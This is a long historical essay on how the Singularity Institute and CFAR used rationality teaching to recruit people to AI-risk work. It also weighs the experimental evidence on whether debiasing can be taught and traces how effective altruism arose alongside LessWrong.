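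The staff then listed seven plans for the coming year, none of which was to teach rationality. The omission would be strange if teaching were one of the Institute's main aims, unless the staff expected somebody else to do it. They may have, since organisers filed the papers in July for the separate nonprofit that became CFAR. The organisers could have wanted a separate organisation because they thought teaching rationality was worthwhile for its own sake, or because they thought more people would come to a camp if its host didn't have "Singularity" in its name.

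One commenter doubted that the camp had been "wildly successful" and asked how outsiders would know if it had failed. Most of the other early comments came from people giving money. A reader called Rain gave $5,100, the entire balance of a bank account, after donating 26% of their gross income the year before. Another gave £300, a tenth of the pay from a summer internship. Donors who had promised to match these gifts included Zvi Mowshowitz, a LessWrong writer, and "Clippy", an account whose owner pretended to be an AI that wanted only to make paperclips.

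By 2011 a site about rationality was raising money for AI research from some very committed readers, as Yudkowsky had hoped two years earlier. The staff very likely noticed that the site brought in donations, but that doesn't mean Yudkowsky ran it for the money.

### Salamon's recollections

Anna Salamon's *What's going on at CFAR?* (December 2025) is the frankest account by anyone who was there. She published it to raise money for the Center for Applied Rationality, which had resumed workshops that year after a long break.

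She recalled that when she began working on AI risk in 2008, about twenty people worldwide worked on the problem, adding up to perhaps five full-time equivalents. If that is right, one full-time recruit would have increased the total by a fifth. Anyone who believed the danger was real would have found it hard to help a clever mathematician improve his judgement without also hoping to recruit him.

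Salamon worked on CFAR from 2012 to 2020, at first because Yudkowsky suggested it. About 1,900 people attended its longer programmes in all. Salamon wrote that a large majority of CFAR's donations in those years came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI (the renamed Singularity Institute) or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. A good part of the income from workshops, which cost $3,900 at the time, came from effective altruists who expected to become better at doing good.

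She was "scared about AI risk, all the time" and tried but failed to put this fear aside at the workshops. The guests who seemed most worth her attention were those who might do good research on AI safety, followed by those who might donate, organise former guests, or spread the group's ideas. She was too tired to take much interest in people who were good at making things or had unfamiliar ways of doing research. She now regrets this, and thinks that she and other leaders taught the guests to judge one another in the same narrow way.

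In 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that recruiting through rationality would work only if the teachers cared about their students for the students' own sake. By Salamon's account, she and some of her colleagues often didn't. She describes them as frightened people who had good reason to be curious about their guests but stronger reason to hurry, and she doesn't describe a plan to deceive anyone.

Salamon said she also wanted CFAR to give people working on AI risk a community, because they felt cut off from nearly everyone around them. This purpose was separate from both recruitment and teaching rationality for its own sake, and it helps to explain why the workshops put so much effort into friendship.

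By contrast, she remembers the commenters and meetup groups around Overcoming Bias from 2007 to 2011 as broad and deep, but not a "school of thought". Many readers who wrote about the blog's future in November 2008 never mentioned AI, which supports her account.

Salamon's account calls for caution because she was writing up to 17 years after the events and had changed her mind about organisations around 2020. She was also asking readers to support a new CFAR by contrasting it with the old one, which gave her some reason to make the old one look worse. Most of what she confesses happened after 2012, when there was more money and effective altruism had a name. Still, people seldom invent unflattering stories about themselves, and her account of the donors fits what the Institute's staff told Karnofsky in 2011.

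A history of LessWrong on the Alignment Forum gives much the same order of priorities for Yudkowsky. Its contributors say that he tried and failed to teach people to use Bayes' theorem, then went largely quiet on the SL4 mailing list to work on AI safety. When he made less progress than he wanted, he turned to teaching the skills that safety research requires, planning to return to research once the culture could sustain itself. They wrote this years later, probably with his own explanations in mind, so it is not independent evidence.

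### Rival accounts of where it came from

Other writers have looked to the rationality community's origins to explain its purpose. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that it belongs to a group of seven related ideologies, which they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism (a 1990s movement that hoped for unlimited progress through technology), singularitarianism, cosmism (a vision of humans spreading through space and merging with machines), Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority). Gebru and Torres trace all seven to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, which sought to improve the human race by controlling who had children. In their view, the hope of building a superintelligence continues that project.

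The link with transhumanism is solid. SL4 was a transhumanist mailing list, Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and both Hanson and Yudkowsky had written to the Extropians' list. The link with eugenics is weaker and less direct. It depends partly on Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and later led the British Eugenics Society, and partly on the value people in these movements place on intelligence. Yet much of LessWrong's teaching was about how easily intelligent people go wrong, and Yudkowsky thought people could learn to do better.

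James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to an early version of the argument in 2023, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and saying that it ignored the many left-wing transhumanists. Hughes had helped to run transhumanist organisations, so he was defending his own side. Ozy Brennan, a writer close to the rationality community, argued in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that the label lumps together people who disagree about a lot. Both objections have some force. Hanson and Yudkowsky would both count as members of the bundle, but they disagreed about AI and how to make people more rational.

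Scholars still use the idea. *Whose Safety?* (Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, 2026) builds on it to argue that research on AI safety neglects racism because of where the field came from. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Part of the reason that number is so low is that they put papers mainly about discrimination under ethics and allowed each paper only one category. The count also can't explain why a few people in California were teaching probability in 2009, because it covers papers from the 2020s, most of them by people who had nothing to do with Overcoming Bias.

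In *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described the community as a network of people who share moral convictions and ideas about what counts as knowledge. They examined its web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer to such a group learns how to argue and what to worry about from the same people at the same time. Wei Dai had noticed this happening to him during his week at the Institute's house. Learning both together would make teaching and recruiting hard to separate, even if nobody was trying to combine them.

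The programmer Eric Raymond gave a different account of the community's origins in a 2021 LessWrong essay, "Rationalism before the Sequences". He traced the community's spirit to General Semantics, a system of mental training from Alfred Korzybski's 1933 book *Science and Sanity*, and to the science fiction readers who took it up. Korzybski wanted people to stop confusing words with the things they describe, and his slogan "the map is not the territory" later became one of LessWrong's favourite sayings. In 1945, 65 years before Yudkowsky began his Harry Potter novel, a magazine serialised A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, whose hero uses this sort of training to fight a conspiracy.

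Raymond was partly describing his own youth, and he wasn't claiming to list the sources of Yudkowsky's ideas. But if he is right, people wanted lessons in clear thinking long before anyone gave them a reason to fear AI. Korzybski, who had served in the First World War, had an ulterior motive too. He hoped that saner habits of thought would help prevent another catastrophe.

Gebru and Torres better explain the interest in AI, while Raymond better explains the interest in rationality lessons. Neither account is much evidence of motive, because people can inherit an idea from one group and use it for something else.

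### What each motive would predict

If rationality was only a means, the staff should have favoured the students who were most useful for AI, judged the teaching by what it brought in, and dropped it when they found a better way to recruit. Salamon says she did favour those students, and the staff's remark about the fellows comes close to judging the teaching by what it brought in. The third prediction fits less well. Yudkowsky intended to go back to AI, but his colleagues set up a new organisation to carry on the teaching and kept it going for years after 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave them a much more direct way to interest people in AI.

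If the Institute had valued rationality only as an end, it should have tried to teach as many people as possible, whether or not they could do mathematics. Yudkowsky had described what that would involve, from magazines to classroom lessons. Instead, the Institute spent much of its money on a house for fellows and then on camps for people it had selected. Yudkowsky's essays and novel were free to everyone, but Luke Muehlhauser defended the novel in 2012 as a way to find supporters and mathematicians.

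The closest thing to the runner's pill came only in 2025. Salamon had stopped asking people to attend, work at or pay for CFAR because it would help with AI, but she still wanted to run workshops. She didn't yet know whether they could survive without the old donors, and said she would rather close CFAR than go back to the old way of raising money. By then she clearly valued the teaching for itself, though she wrote that her reasons still had something to do with AI safety.

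Between 2006 and 2012, the Institute treated rationality mainly as a way to recruit for AI risk. Its staff liked the subject, and Yudkowsky thought the recruiting would fail unless they did, but they usually put AI first when deciding whom to invite and what to tell donors. Many of the Institute's readers had come for the psychology or for help with their own lives, and had never agreed to be part of a recruiting plan.

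## Could rationality be taught?

Scott Alexander posted *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* on 9 April 2009, six weeks after LessWrong opened. He told the site's readers that the techniques they were learning had probably done little for them.

He agreed that someone who reasons very badly would gain a lot by learning to reason like an intelligent person who knows some science. He doubted the benefits of going from there to the methods on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, which he called "x-rationality". By benefits he meant money, status, popularity or scientific discoveries, not the pleasure of understanding things better, which he had enjoyed a great deal.

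Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, had already asked readers how x-rationality had improved their lives. Only a handful replied, and few of their answers were practical. Anna Salamon gave an impressive list but was surprised to see so few success stories, since coincidence and the placebo effect alone should have produced some. Alexander added that people who have spent months studying something want to believe it helped.

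### Why better reasoning might not help

Alexander, like the commenter on Yudkowsky's dojo post who had blamed akrasia, thought most people lacked willpower more than good judgement. He compared this to a chemical reaction, in which adding more of one ingredient does nothing once another has run out.

He also thought people were usually sensible about their own business, even when their opinions on politics or religion were wild. Much of their skill doesn't involve explicit reasoning. A good pool player's shots obey differential equations, but studying calculus won't make you good at pool. Success also depends on many other things, including height, social skills and luck.

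He guessed that the correlation between x-rationality and success was about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in a business like finance. If both follow a bell curve, the chance that a person in the more rational half of a group is also in the more successful half is

1/2 + arcsin(0.1)/π ≈ 53%

compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. At 0.2 it would be 56%. An advantage that small might still be worth having, but nobody would notice it by looking around at their friends.

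Alexander proposed that readers count their conscious decisions for a week or so. For each one, they would note whether they had reasoned about it, whether there was at least a one-in-three chance that x-rationality had changed the answer, and whether they had then done what they decided. He had tried this for a few days and found that he made fewer conscious decisions than he expected, almost never used x-rationality, and often didn't follow his conclusions when he did.

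One reader replied with a list of mistakes that intelligent people predictably make. They train for years for a career without looking up what it pays or how many applicants get in. They drive when they are tired but avoid swimming because of sharks. Somebody answered that reading this list would help more than reading all of LessWrong, which would take at least 256 times as long. That's a good objection to long courses, although such a list can only include mistakes that somebody has already spotted.

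Another commenter imagined a world where the only way to get very rich is to win a lottery. Tickets cost more than they pay out on average, so sensible people don't buy them, and all the richest people are fools. More rational people could therefore do better on average without producing any of the spectacular successes that Holden Karnofsky later asked the Singularity Institute for.

A commenter called pjeby, who coached people for a living, thought relying on conscious decisions was a mistake and recommended retraining your automatic reactions beforehand. A reader who looked up the technique found websites that promised to solve most of his problems but gave the details only to people who paid for a seminar. The reader said this pattern usually went with dishonesty and hoped pjeby was an exception, but LessWrong had no agreed way to check.

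### What psychologists knew in 2009

Psychologists couldn't have settled the argument, because they had spent far more effort finding biases than trying to cure them. For *Giving Debiasing Away* (2009), Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield searched the main database of psychological research and found 1,211 references to cognitive bias and 158 to debiasing. In the same journal that July, *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?* (2009) called for psychologists to start looking for remedies.

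The most promising remedy was to make people consider the opposite. In 1984 Charles Lord and colleagues gave people research on the death penalty and told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same if it had produced the opposite results. This made people less one-sided, but telling them to be fair and unbiased did not. Lilienfeld and colleagues also mentioned evidence that when clinicians delayed a diagnosis, they showed less confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that you are right.

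Explaining a bias to people reduced it in some studies but not in others. The psychologist Hal Arkes called such explanations "absolutely worthless" when used alone, because people don't notice what is influencing them. Telling people to imagine alternatives could backfire. When they tried to think of many ways an event might have turned out differently, they found it hard and became more certain that it had been inevitable.

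The biggest problem was poor transfer, meaning that people usually didn't apply a lesson to problems that looked different from the ones in class. Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel Prizes and still insisted, against overwhelming evidence, that vitamin C could treat cancer.

At least one study was an encouraging exception. In the 1980s Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett had students in a statistics course telephoned at home for what seemed to be a survey about sport. One question was why the best batting averages after two weeks of a baseball season are always higher than the best at the end. The reason is that a short run of games leaves more room for luck. Students called near the end of the course were more likely to mention chance than those called near the beginning. But these students had taken a whole course with homework and exams, which is very different from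 reading a blog.

### An hour with a detective game

American intelligence agencies paid for some of the best later research, after analysts had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two ways to teach people about bias in a single session, a 30-minute video and a computer game lasting about an hour. In the game, players look for a missing neighbour, make decisions on thin evidence, and then learn how biased those decisions were.

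In the first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh took a test of three biases, including confirmation bias, then watched the video or played the game, and took another version of the test. Eight weeks later, 196 of them took a third version online. In the second experiment, 238 people did the same for three other biases, including anchoring, and 192 took the last test after 12 weeks.

| Training | Fall in bias score, same day | Fall at follow-up | Effect size at follow-up |
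|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% | 1.11 |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% | 0.66 |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% | 1.16 |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% | 1.07 |

These are large effects for such short lessons. The game taught only three of the six kinds of confirmation bias on the test, but players also improved on the other three. Eight weeks later, they did about equally well on the taught and untaught kinds.

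In the first experiment, people who watched the video became better than those who played the game at recognising and naming biases, but their own answers improved less. Knowing what confirmation bias is and avoiding it seem to be partly separate skills, which is awkward for anyone who teaches by writing essays. The players had practised avoiding it and received feedback. The second experiment gives less support to the idea that the skills are separate, because the video did nearly as well as the game.

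Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the game or the video, so they could compare the two fairly. But they had no group that got neither, so the experiments can't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from taking a similar test again or from working out what the researchers wanted to see. Several of the researchers had also helped make the games, although outside analysts checked their results.

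### A test nobody announced

People might avoid a bias when they know someone is testing them for it, then forget about it at work. *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes an experiment designed to get round this problem. The researchers offered the detective game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, as free training in managerial decisions. The students also had to solve a case in one of their ordinary classes, and nobody told them it was connected to the game.

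In the case, each student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. The prize money makes racing attractive, and a graph of past engine failures shows no clear link with temperature. A second graph shows the races without failures, and comparing the two shows that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a cold night stiffened its seals.

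Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race. Of the 182 who had, 58.8% did. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.722 × 0.278/108 + 0.588 × 0.412/182) ≈ 5.6 points

so the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 24 points. On average the trained students had played the game 18 days earlier. Those who had played it at least six weeks earlier chose to race slightly more often than those who had played it within 11 days, but the groups were too small for the gap to mean much.

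This is the best evidence that a short lesson can change a decision when nobody mentions bias. But it covers only one decision in one school, and most of the trained students still got it wrong. Students also picked their own training dates, so the keener ones may have gone first. The trained group did score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. Sellier and colleagues allowed for this, and also looked at only the 50 students who played within a day of the case, before or after. The difference in that group was even larger, 50% against 86%, so keenness is less likely to explain the result.

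### Forecasting real events

From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers among others, tested whether training could improve people's forecasts. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of future events in world politics, and the organisers randomly assigned some of them to a lesson lasting less than an hour. The lesson taught them, for example, to start from how often similar things had happened before and to look back at their mistakes.

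The organisers used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened:

(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If you say 70% and the event happens, you score (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it doesn't happen, you score 0.49.

Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that, in each of the four years, people who had taken the lesson scored 6% to 11% better than those who hadn't. For example, someone who gives 55% to an event that then happens scores about 0.20. A 10% improvement would lower that to about 0.18, the score for saying 58%.

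The lesson made forecasts slightly more accurate, and the effect lasted for months. The contest came close to the test Yudkowsky had wanted in 2009, since outsiders set the questions and checked the answers against real events. But the forecasters knew they were in a contest and had been trained specifically for it. The results don't show that they chose better careers or argued more fairly with their families.

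### The review of 2025

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Across the 41 trials that measured how often students fell for a bias and whose results could be combined, training improved scores by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.39. This means a randomly chosen trained student would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time.

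The true effect may be even smaller than 0.26. The reviewers judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws that could distort its result, and they saw some signs that researchers had left disappointing trials unpublished. They also couldn't tell whether the students reasoned any better outside the classroom. When the University of Queensland (2025) announced the review, it told the public that training could reverse "erroneous thinking", which is a very optimistic description of an effect of this size.

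The average is much smaller than the effects of the detective game. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Morewedge and colleagues measured each person's improvement against how much improvement varied between people, and had no untrained group whose improvement they could subtract. The findings also conflict on which biases are hard to reduce. The reviewers found it hard to stop people from judging probability by resemblance, the mistake that makes Linda seem likely to be a feminist bank teller, but that bias shrank the most in the Pittsburgh experiments.

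Professionals seem to learn about as much as students. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave 40 minutes of training to 71 people who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and to 118 master's students. The analysts started with less confirmation bias than the students. Both groups improved, but the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions afterwards. The researchers tested everyone just before and just after the lesson and had no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

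People's estimates of their own bias were unrelated to how biased their answers were. This is a problem for measuring rationality by asking people whether they have become more rational.

### Findings that didn't last

A course on bias also has to teach biases that exist. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students who had unscrambled sentences containing words linked to old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle", walked more slowly afterwards. Psychologists call this priming, and by the late 2000s they had published many striking examples. Yudkowsky wrote about priming on Overcoming Bias in 2007. In March 2009 Alexander warned LessWrong's readers that almost anything they came across could sway their judgement for the next few minutes. Within days, Salamon and a co-author built on his warning in a post about protecting your beliefs from your own past behaviour.

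In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment with more people, timing them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The words made no difference to walking speed. In a second experiment they told some of the assistants running it to expect slow walking, and the students walked slowly only for those assistants.

The theory that willpower is a limited supply also did badly when it was retested. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had resisted a plate of chocolate biscuits gave up sooner on a puzzle, as if they had used up some of their willpower. The theory appealed to people who agreed with Alexander that willpower was what they lacked. When 23 laboratories tested a version of it on more than 2,000 people in 2016, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. People do fail to do what they have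 decided to do, but the result cast doubt on this explanation of why.

The older research on judgement held up much better. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues published a project that repeated 13 experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups. Anchoring, the effect of Tversky and Kahneman's rigged wheel, was at least as strong as in the original studies. People still chose differently depending on whether researchers described the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost, though the effect was smaller than before. Priming people with pictures of the American flag or of money had almost no effect. Other researchers have repeatedly found that people rate Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although fewer do so when asked how many people like her fit each description.

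Most of what the Sequences taught about judgement therefore rested on solid experiments. But studying biases didn't stop LessWrong's writers from believing in priming, nor did it stop Kahneman, the leading expert. In 2011 he told readers of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that they had no choice but to accept the priming results. Six years later he admitted that he had put too much faith in small studies, a mistake he and Tversky had described in a 1971 paper.

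### The camps and their surveys

The Singularity Institute's evidence that its 2011 minicamp worked came mainly from the people who attended. At the end, staff asked them to rate from zero to ten how glad they were that they had come, and the average was above nine. For the longer boot camp that followed, the evidence is mostly what participants wrote about it. Participants may have been happy because they learned a lot, or because they enjoyed the company and made friends.

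In 2012 CFAR tried something closer to the trial Yudkowsky had asked for. It chose at random among some of its applicants so that it could later compare the people it admitted with those it turned away. The design was right, but the groups were small and the comparison settled very little.

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a workshop is as good as the average training in the 2025 review, and improves some score by 0.26 standard deviations. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

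√(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32

which is larger than the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, CFAR would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.26² ≈ 230

people in each group. (The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the usual standards for avoiding false alarms and missed effects.) At 25 guests a time, that is more than nine full workshops, plus another 230 applicants willing to stay away and answer surveys. A new organisation that lived partly on workshop fees could hardly afford this in 2012. It would have been more feasible later, since CFAR went on to run about sixty retreats, and it could have drawn lots to decide who came in spring and who waited until autumn.

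CFAR chose a cheaper method. In December 2015 Dan Keys, who worked on its research, published a study of more than a hundred participants who had answered the same questions before a workshop and about a year afterwards. On average they had become somewhat more satisfied with their lives and more confident that they could deal with problems. The follow-up was much longer than in most debiasing experiments, and people care more about these outcomes than about a test score. But Keys acknowledged that the study had no control group.

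Without a control group, nobody can tell how the same people would have fared if they had not attended. Many participants were in their twenties, when careers and relationships often improve anyway. Those who got nothing from the workshop may have skipped the second survey. Most who answered it had paid $3,900 and may have wanted to believe the money was well spent.

People may also sign up for a workshop when their lives are going badly. Suppose guests book when they are half a standard deviation less satisfied than average, and that answers given a year apart have a correlation of 0.6. After a year you would expect them to be only

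0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

standard deviations below average. They would have gained 0.2 without going anywhere, nearly as much as the average trained student in the review. None of this shows that the workshops failed. It means that the survey would probably have looked encouraging even if they had.

By 2019 some of CFAR's friends were worried about this. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public question session, Ben Pace complained that CFAR was learning things it never wrote down in a form others could check. CFAR co-founder Michael "Valentine" Smith had claimed that introspection had transformed his life, and seemed puzzled when somebody asked for evidence a third party could verify. Adam Scholl, a staff member, replied that CFAR was trying to help create scientists more than to do science. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves open whether CFAR was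 succeeding. Salamon said that a good number of AI safety researchers gave CFAR some credit for how they thought. They might have become researchers anyway, so this evidence has the same weakness as the survey.

### Salamon's explanation

In *Comment reply* (2022), Anna Salamon tried to explain why CFAR hadn't got further towards an art of rationality that really works. She called her explanation "personal guesswork" and said that other people from CFAR saw things differently.

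Salamon's main idea was that teaching that only feels effective is easier to produce than effective teaching. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky had described pupils who "guess the teacher's password", repeating the words that earn a good mark without understanding them. Salamon thought CFAR's instructors had done this in reverse, keeping or dropping a class according to whether they found it convincing, whether guests liked it, and whether guests seemed to change in ways the staff approved of. They paid much less attention to whether it helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the workshop.

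Checking whether a class makes people more rational is slow and often disappointing, and it doesn't make the class any more popular. Even if everyone is honest, an instructor who skips the checking will have more polished material and will gradually get more attention from colleagues.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters. If you try ten classes and keep the one that guests like best, you can expect it to be about 1.5 standard deviations more popular than the average class. If popularity has a correlation of 0.2 with real benefit, the winner will be only

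1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

standard deviations more useful than average. If there is no correlation, all that effort makes the workshop more enjoyable and no more useful. Yudkowsky had described untested schools of psychotherapy multiplying in much this way, and LessWrong's founders had read his warning.

Salamon had hoped that guests' own goals, such as better careers, relationships or grades, would keep the teaching honest. But people can often feel they are making progress on such goals by getting better at persuading others, or themselves. She thought mathematics, programming and woodwork were better tests, because confidence doesn't make a proof correct or a table leg fit. Her worry about AI didn't keep the teaching honest either, because it would take years to learn whether a class had made the world safer, while she could see by the end of the week whether it had made guests more interested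 in the subject.

Salamon's best example is a technique she invented called internal double crux. You hold a conversation between the part of you that accepts an argument and the part that doesn't feel it is true, until they agree. She got the idea from the way mathematicians reread a proof they have already checked until they can see why the result had to be true. Many guests spent about 90 minutes using it to consider whether the danger from AI was real. Salamon featured it prominently in some of CFAR's workshops, in large part because it often persuaded people to take that danger seriously.

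She later came to think that it often let the articulate part of a person overrule a part that was right. A man she calls Bob had burned out working on AI safety. After a session with her, he was no longer worried about burning out, and he would have counted as a success in an exit survey. He went back to the work and burned out again about a year later.

Salamon's explanation fits the experiments fairly well. Players of the detective game found out straight away which of their answers were wrong, and the Good Judgment Project's forecasters found out once events had happened, but CFAR's guests mostly found out how they felt rather than whether they were right. A simpler explanation is also possible, that four days of training in anything rarely changes an adult much. Salamon has since said she isn't satisfied with what she wrote.

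### The workshops since 2025

In November 2025 CFAR ran its first standard workshop since 2022, and in January 2026 it ran another near Austin, Texas. About two thirds of the material was old. Salamon had announced the workshops in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, where she asked readers what data to collect and how to give participants more problems that would show them when they were wrong. She admired people at the Burning Man festival who experiment with their identities but also have to repair electronics in a desert without spare parts.

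Fees ran from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and guests could ask for a refund if, two weeks after getting home, they didn't think it had been worth it. The refund offer is a stricter test than a survey on the last day, since CFAR loses money if guests are unhappy, but it still only tests whether they are satisfied.

Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR until 2019 and directed its curriculum, replied that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He said that some staff had sometimes put their own undisclosed aims ahead of guests' interests, though he thought at least 95% of guests had been unaffected. He declined to give details, and another commenter objected that this made the charge impossible to answer. If a few guests were harmed, that would be very hard to see in an average score.

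Salamon judged the November workshop mainly by exit surveys and by how the staff felt. In *What's going on at CFAR?* she reported that the guests' favourite activity was "Questing", a three-and-a-half-hour session in which they took ten-minute turns working on whatever they liked with a partner's help. Similar sessions in earlier years had left many people feeling hurried or attacked, but this one felt friendly. She also told donors that randomised trials hadn't verified most of what CFAR teaches.

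In June 2026, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene's *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* invited applications for a third workshop that autumn. A guest had posted *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* in February, after noticing how little there was online about what happens at the workshops.

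## How much did effective altruism take from the rationality community?

*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, asked 813 members of the movement how they first heard of it. The most common answer was LessWrong, which 255 people named. Three named CFAR.

By one account, effective altruism grew largely out of LessWrong. By another, it came from the moral philosopher Peter Singer, economists who ran randomised trials in poor countries, GiveWell, and a few Oxford philosophers, all of whom met the rationality community later. Outsiders have given both accounts. *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, credits the idea to two Oxford philosophers, while a writer for The New Atlantis in 2024 called Yudkowsky one of the movement's leaders.

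William MacAskill, who co-founded the Oxford groups, told an interviewer that three movements had merged: GiveWell, LessWrong and Giving What We Can. In *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, Anthis (2022) counts at least four, adding Felicifia, a utilitarian forum where he had been active.

### Singer, worms and Oxford

In 1972, during a famine in Bangladesh, Singer asked what you would do if you walked past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone thinks they should wade in, even if it ruins a good suit. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries have the same duty to save strangers abroad when the sacrifice is small.

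As a student, Toby Ord often heard a version of this as an objection. If he believed such things, people asked, why didn't he give all his money to the starving in Africa? According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, he came to find the suggestion sensible. He worked out that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that if he became a professor but went on living like a student, he could cure about 42,000 people over his life:

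42,000 × £24 ≈ £1 million

Ord launched Giving What We Can to find others who would do something similar. In its first year, 64 people joined and together pledged $21 million.

Matt Wage, who took Singer's ethics class at Princeton in 2009, did much the same calculation on his own. He worked out that by giving a tenth of an average income to a very effective charity, such as one that hands out bed nets against malaria, he could save about a hundred lives. Singer describes him in *What Is Effective Altruism?*, the opening chapter of a 2015 book.

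These calculations need a cost per life saved or per cure, and randomised trials made such figures more believable. In one well-known trial, Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied a project that treated children for intestinal worms at 75 Kenyan schools. The schools joined in stages, so the economists could compare those that already had the pills with those still waiting. They reported in 2004 that the pills cut school absence by about a quarter. (Other researchers later disputed parts of the analysis.) GiveWell went on to recommend deworming charities. Of the people Hurford and colleagues surveyed, 114 had donated to one of these charities, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, more than to any other charity except the Against Malaria Foundation.

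None of this depended on LessWrong. Singer published his article before Yudkowsky was born, economists were running trials in the 1990s, and GiveWell's founders started out as colleagues in finance who couldn't find good data on charities. For the giving and the charity research, the second account is clearly right.

### Contact before the name

The words "effective altruism" seem to have appeared first among Yudkowsky's readers. In January 2003, someone called Anand wrote a page with that title for the wiki attached to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started. Anand argued that giving $1,000 to an AIDS foundation is better than spending it on jewellery, but that if you know of a less touching way to help humanity more, you should choose that. This argument could pass for a modern introduction to the movement, but Anand gave work on the Singularity as the best example of such a way to help.

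Yudkowsky used a similar phrase in *Scope Insensitivity*, his post on the drowning birds, where he told readers that to be "an effective altruist" they must think with the part of the brain that handles zeroes on paper. The post first appeared on 14 May 2007, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Scope Insensitivity*. The surviving copy includes later edits, since its first footnote cites a report dated 2010, so it can't prove on its own that the phrase is original. But Yudkowsky later said that he had used it once in 2007.

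In March 2014, MacAskill posted *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*. One commenter complained that Oxford was getting the credit, and thought it a stretch to call the term an independent reinvention, since Ord and others there read LessWrong. Yudkowsky disagreed. He replied that there are only so many things you can call it, and that he would be more surprised if Ord remembered the phrase than if he didn't. That seems right, and having used the phrase once in a post about birds is a weak basis for claiming credit for the movement.

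People's discussions are better evidence of contact. In early 2009, Anna Salamon was still explaining to Yudkowsky what GiveWell was. By December 2010, LessWrong was holding an essay contest on how to explain "efficient charity", which Scott Alexander won. The organiser was Roko Mijic, whose idea about a vengeful AI had caused a big dispute that summer. *When Did EA Start?* (2023) treats the contest as a sign of a movement, because people were working together to present shared ideas in a way that would help them spread.

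The groups also argued with each other. MacAskill recalled that in the early days of Giving What We Can, Ord would debate people on LessWrong about whether global health was the right thing to work on, and that Ord's view was "Well, we're actually doing something." In August 2011 Holden Karnofsky used Bayesian reasoning to defend GiveWell's caution in "Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally".

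His argument works like this. Suppose you believe that most charities do about 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. Then somebody shows you a calculation that their charity does 100 units. If the calculation is rough, with a standard error of 10, you should weight each number by one over the square of its uncertainty:

(1 × 1 + 100 × 0.01) / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 2

So you should expect about 2 units. If the calculation were as reliable as your starting belief, you would expect about 50. These numbers are only an illustration. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will often prefer a charity with good evidence to one with a bigger but vaguer promise.

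Many of these people overlapped on Felicifia. Seth Baum started it around the end of 2006, and EA Forum editors credit Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper with the version that replaced it in 2008. Its members included Ord and MacAskill from Oxford, as well as Carl Shulman and Rob Wiblin, who later wrote for Overcoming Bias. In September 2011, a member named Östman asked the others to comment on a questionnaire he was drafting, in *Existential risk survey study*. One question was whether reducing the risk of human extinction mattered more or less than foreign aid.

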